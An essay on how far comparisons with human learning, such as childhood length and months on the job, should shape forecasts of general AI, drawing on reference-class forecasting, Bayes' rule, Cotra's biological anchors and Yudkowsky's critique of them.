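Sceptics have accurately described how machines differ from people. Models still need far more data than children, and their weights still don't change while they work. But sceptics have predicted poorly when they inferred that a machine couldn't do something until such a difference was gone. Collins thought fluent language required a place in society, and Bouchard thought new ideas required human-like generalisation, but models gained both abilities in other ways. BabyVision may be another small example, if Fable 5 follows a tangled line by writing a program where a child would use her eyes.

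Dexterity is the main exception, because robots still lack the ability itself. They may have fewer ways around the problem, since there is no written record of what it feels like to tie a shoelace.

Karpathy and Patel both base their forecasts on the belief that agents need to retain what they learn from experience before they can replace an employee. If long contexts and good notes are enough for most jobs, agents could become useful employees well before either man expects, even without updating their weights from experience.

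## How much weight a comparison with humans should carry in a forecast

Karpathy and Patel reason from a case they know, the human employee, to one that doesn't exist yet. Forecasters have a standard method for this kind of reasoning, which works well for roads because people have built many of them.

### Forecasting from similar cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and their guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. He answered that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and the curriculum got little use.

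Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, uses this story to introduce reference-class forecasting. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. The expert already knew about the other teams when he made his first guess, but he hadn't thought to use that knowledge. Kahneman explained in *McKinsey Quarterly* that the second question shifted the expert's attention from the team's own plans to similar cases.

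Plans are often too optimistic because many things can go wrong. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) points out that builders finish on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather stays good. If there are twenty independent conditions like these, each with a 95% chance of being met, the chance that at least one fails is 64%. A forecaster can allow for such failures by looking up how long earlier buildings took, without predicting which condition will fail.

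Flyvbjerg divides the method into three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project.
2. Find out how their results were distributed.
3. Decide where the new project belongs in that distribution.

For British transport planners, he used a class of 172 completed roads. Half of them went over budget by more than about 15%, and a fifth by more than 32%. Planners who estimate a road at £100 million and want an 80% chance of staying within budget should therefore ask for £132 million.

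Kahneman and Tversky also make use of what an expert knows about the particular case. Their formula moves the expert's estimate towards the class average:

forecast = class average + r × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between the expert's past estimates and the actual outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, while similar novels average 4,000. If she correctly picks the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, r is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If she did no better than chance, r would be zero and the forecast would be 4,000.

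### A class with one member

The reference class for the argument from childhood is all known general agents, which includes only one species. McKinsey's *Beating the odds in market entry* recommends that companies considering a new market use a reference class of at least five similar decisions.

A forecaster needs to know how much learning time differs among designs for a general agent. The billions of children who have grown up are all examples of one design, with the same kind of brain and body, so they show only how much childhoods differ among people. There is also no record of earlier forecasts and results from which to calculate r.

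Flyvbjerg acknowledges that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss outcomes beyond anything in the past. Kahneman and Tversky call some forecasts "essentially unique", such as the date of a cure for leukaemia. An expert then has only the details of the case to go on, and people tend to be overconfident when that happens. In studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but the answer typically fell outside those ranges more than a quarter of the time.

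A forecaster can sometimes get a larger reference class by changing the quantity being compared. It is hard to compare the development costs of two very different products, but easier to compare the percentages by which they exceeded their budgets. Similarly, a forecaster can ask how much more practice machines have needed than people to learn particular skills, instead of how long a general agent takes to train. EfficientZero V2 needed about as much practice as people did on the simple Atari games it mastered. Each AlphaStar agent needed several hundred times as much practice as a StarCraft professional, and leading language models are trained on at least 50,000 times as many words as a person hears and reads by adulthood.

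These ratios vary too much to give a useful estimate of how much experience a general agent would need. The calendar times are more consistent, since machines learned Go and StarCraft in days or weeks. But these cases leave out the skills that machines haven't learned yet, such as tying shoelaces in an unfamiliar place. Machines may have learned the skills in these cases first because they could practise them quickly or learn them from records.

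### When the classes disagree

Choosing a reference class "involves both art and science", according to a 2003 article by Dan Lovallo and Kahneman that *The outside view* quotes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people attending paid. Judging by the whole crowd, there is a 99% chance that Alfred, who attended, didn't pay. But Alfred is a former Boy Scout, and nine of the ten former Scouts there paid, which makes the chance 10%. He is also Canadian, and two of the three Canadians paid, which makes it 33%. He is the only Canadian former Scout there, so there is no data on anyone else who is both.

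(In this example, the numbers happen to give the answer. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer must be both, and that can only be Alfred. A fact about the particular case can be worth more than any choice of class.)

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. If two hospital models disagree about thousands of patients, the hospital can check what happened to those patients and correct at least one of the models. General AI will first arrive only once, so forecasters can't correct their forecasts this way. Hájek concludes in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that choosing a class remains a practical problem even after philosophers settle what probability means.

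For general AI, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of reference class. On the lifetime anchor, a human childhood takes about 10²⁴ operations. One estimate for all the brains in the evolutionary history that led to humans is 10⁴³. Even if effective computation keeps growing by a factor of 10.7 each year, getting from the smaller figure to the larger one would take about 18 years.

Comparisons with earlier technologies also give conflicting estimates. In Cotra's report, human inventions typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, but 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Byrnes points out that if machines learned the way brains do, both comparisons would estimate the same ratio. Cotra uses a penalty of 1,000, the point where the two ranges meet.

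### Yudkowsky's critique

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that none of these biological totals should serve even as a starting point. His earliest example is a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive around then.

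Yudkowsky argues that Moravec's forecast failed because Moravec graphed only how much computing power was available. In his view, the date also depends on how much people know about building minds and how much computing power they need given what they know. He also thinks that engineers building a mind and evolution producing one are too different for either to provide a base rate for the other.

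Yudkowsky supports this with a deliberately absurd comparison. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people would see this if they knew more about either.

The best argument for comparing AI with the brain by computation rather than wattage is that AI systems have improved fairly steadily as developers used more computation to train them. It therefore makes sense to ask how much more they will need. But this record comes from artificial neural networks, so it supports extrapolating from past AI systems. It gives no reason to think that progress will reach general AI when training computation matches a brain's total.

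Another reply is that biology can set a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI will take. Cotra argued that by the time one expensive route to it is affordable, somebody will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one. Yudkowsky answered that this works only if the expensive route leads to general AI. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Models have since far surpassed GPT-4, but developers also changed how they train them, so this wasn't an exact test of his guess.

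Even a valid limit may be too distant to help someone decide between forecasts of 2028 and 2040. If the largest training runs kept growing by a factor of 3.6 each year from their 2026 size, they would reach 10⁴³ operations in about 2056.

Yudkowsky also suggests a way to combine the conflicting totals, though he has little faith in it. People who knew nothing about building minds might have to rerun evolution. As they learn more, the computation required falls towards what a single brain uses, but nobody can say how fast.

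He is right that biological totals can't supply a date. Facts about people can still justify changing a forecast, and the size of that change can be calculated.

### How far the length of childhood should move a forecast

Bayes' rule determines how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief, based on how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true compared with if it were false. The numbers below are only illustrations.

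Take the claim that any general agent needs long social learning, and suppose someone starts out 40% confident in it. (This 40% is a personal starting point. Kahneman and Tversky warn against confusing such a figure with a base rate, which comes from counting cases.) If the claim is true, humans are certain to have long childhoods. If it is false, they might have them anyway, because human bodies and brains grow slowly, so give that a 70% chance. Then:

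(0.4 × 1) ÷ (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.4 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 49%

The length of childhood therefore raises confidence in the claim by only nine percentage points. To raise it further, one would have to argue that long childhoods would be unlikely if general agents didn't need them. If the chance of long childhoods in that case were 20% instead of 70%, confidence in the claim would rise to 77%.

Counting each child as separate evidence would be a serious mistake. Counting ten children this way would raise the figure to 96%, although the tenth adds nothing to what the first showed about how humans develop.

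A test on a machine can be much more informative. Suppose developers build a machine without long social learning and have it run a small shop for a year. Give it a 50% chance of success if the claim is false and a 10% chance if the claim is true, since it might get by on luck or an easy shop. Success is then five times likelier if the claim is false:

(0.49 × 0.1) ÷ (0.49 × 0.1 + 0.51 × 0.5) ≈ 16%

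If the machine failed, confidence would rise to about 63% by the same calculation. Before the test, everyone would have to agree on whether training on human writing counts as social learning. Otherwise people could reinterpret the claim to fit either result.

A forecaster also has to convert confidence in the claim into a probability of general AI by a given date. Suppose the chance of general AI by 2032 is 20% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. Someone who is 40% confident in the claim should then put the overall chance at 44%. Taking the length of childhood into account lowers this to about 40%, and the successful shop then raises it to about 54%. On these numbers, one good test moves the forecast more than three times as far as everything we know about the length of childhood.

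### A procedure for using human comparisons

A forecaster who wants to use a comparison with people can go through six steps:

1. Name the quantity to carry over from people to machines, such as years, data, operations or practice attempts.
2. Give a reason why a machine would need a similar amount.
3. List what a machine could use instead.
4. Turn the claim into a prediction with a date and a way to fail.
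5. Change each uncertain number and see how much the answer moves.
6. When results come in, update each premise separately.

Cotra's forecast is a good argument for the fifth step. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, her report gave transformative AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2031. She discussed which inputs mattered most and let readers change them, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suggests that a more formal analysis could have shown how much the forecast depended on the efficiency of methods.

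### Do machines need months on the job?

The claim that an AI needs months on the job to be useful simplifies Patel's complaint about language models, and it leaves unclear what "months" refers to. An employee's first six months contain about 1,000 hours of work and perhaps 2.7 million tokens of reading and conversation. She also receives about 600 corrections, if colleagues correct her five times a day, and sees the firm close its monthly accounts six times. A model can read the text far faster than she can, but the corrections depend on when colleagues have time. Only the monthly accounts take months regardless of who is learning.

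Some of this should carry over to a model, because it can't learn from pretraining what nobody at the firm has written down. But a new employee also spends part of those months learning skills the model already has, such as how to use a spreadsheet.

A model could replace some of the experience by reading old emails and watching recordings of an experienced colleague at work. Several copies could also work in different departments and share notes. Both approaches depend on agents using records well, and agents are still bad at this.

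The claim also needs a date and a definition of "useful". One version would be that, through the end of 2028, managers at no more than five of twenty firms will rate an agent's first week of accounting as highly as the work of an employee who has been there for six months. The managers shouldn't know who did which work. The firms should also test a second agent that has kept records of its work there for six months. If both agents do badly, the problem isn't a lack of time on the job, and waiting longer may not help.

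For the sensitivity analysis, suppose an employee needs six months. A rough formula for an agent is:

time needed = 6 months × e × (1 − f) ÷ c

Here e is the experience the agent needs as a multiple of what a person needs, f is the share of the necessary knowledge it can get from files, and c is the number of copies gathering the rest in parallel. Nobody has measured these numbers for an office job, so the values below are only illustrations.

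| Experience needed, compared with a person | Share learned from files | Copies | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 1 | 3 months |
| 10 times as much | 50% | 1 | 30 months |
| 10 times as much | 50% | 20 | about 6 weeks |
| 10 times as much | 90% | 20 | about 9 days |

The answer ranges from nine days to two and a half years, so the claim of "months" has little support. The number of copies makes a large difference, but extra copies help only if there is enough work for all of them. A firm where one person does the job may have work for only one copy. An agent that has to see how a quarterly tax return turns out may have to wait three months, however many copies there are.

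If the first-week agents did well, a forecaster should become less confident that accounting work requires lasting learning on the job. The result wouldn't show how much text a model needs for pretraining, or whether a robot can dress a child.

The claim is too strong, because agents can already do some well-defined office tasks on their first day. A weaker claim that is easier to defend is that an agent won't match an experienced employee at work that depends on a firm's unwritten knowledge until it has learned that knowledge. We don't know how many months that takes.

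### Real deficits and wrong dates

Arguments like Patel's can identify a real weakness even if the date they predict is wrong, and this is the best defence of them. Patel's complaint that models don't improve with practice has mostly held up in later tests, and Brooks's comparison with a six-year-old is still a good description of what robot hands can't do. Developers can use such comparisons to decide what to work on without believing the dates.

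To predict a date from a weakness, a forecaster must also assume that a machine can't do the job until the weakness is gone, and that fixing it will take a certain number of years. Collins's forecast about language failed because the first assumption was wrong. Observing people can't establish either one, because it doesn't show what other designs could do or how fast engineers will work. So it is fairer to score the claim about the weakness separately from the date.

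This defence works only if a test could show that the weakness has gone. Patel's complaint meets that condition because one can measure whether an agent improves over a hundred hours. Someone who complains that machines lack "real understanding" would first have to say what a machine that had it would do differently.

### Human comparisons that favour early dates

Optimists also argue from comparisons with people that efficient general AI must be close. A brain runs on 20 watts, and a person becomes competent after hearing and reading about 200 million words. These facts count only against the view that such efficient learning is impossible. They would be equally true whether general AI arrived in 2030 or in 2100, so by Bayes' rule they shouldn't change anyone's odds between those dates.

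Byrnes's guess about the single graphics card has the same limitation, because a small computing requirement doesn't show when somebody will find the method.

Evidence against the argument from childhood doesn't by itself show that general AI will arrive early either. In the shop example, the estimated chance of general AI by 2032 rose to 54% only because the calculation assumed a 60% chance if long social learning was unnecessary. That 60% has to be based on other evidence, such as measured progress in AI systems.

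*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* warns against the opposite mistake, which it calls the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy": concluding that because a forecast is unreliable, one can keep expecting nothing unusual. Cotra's forecast was unreliable, as her critics said, but its main error was to underestimate progress.
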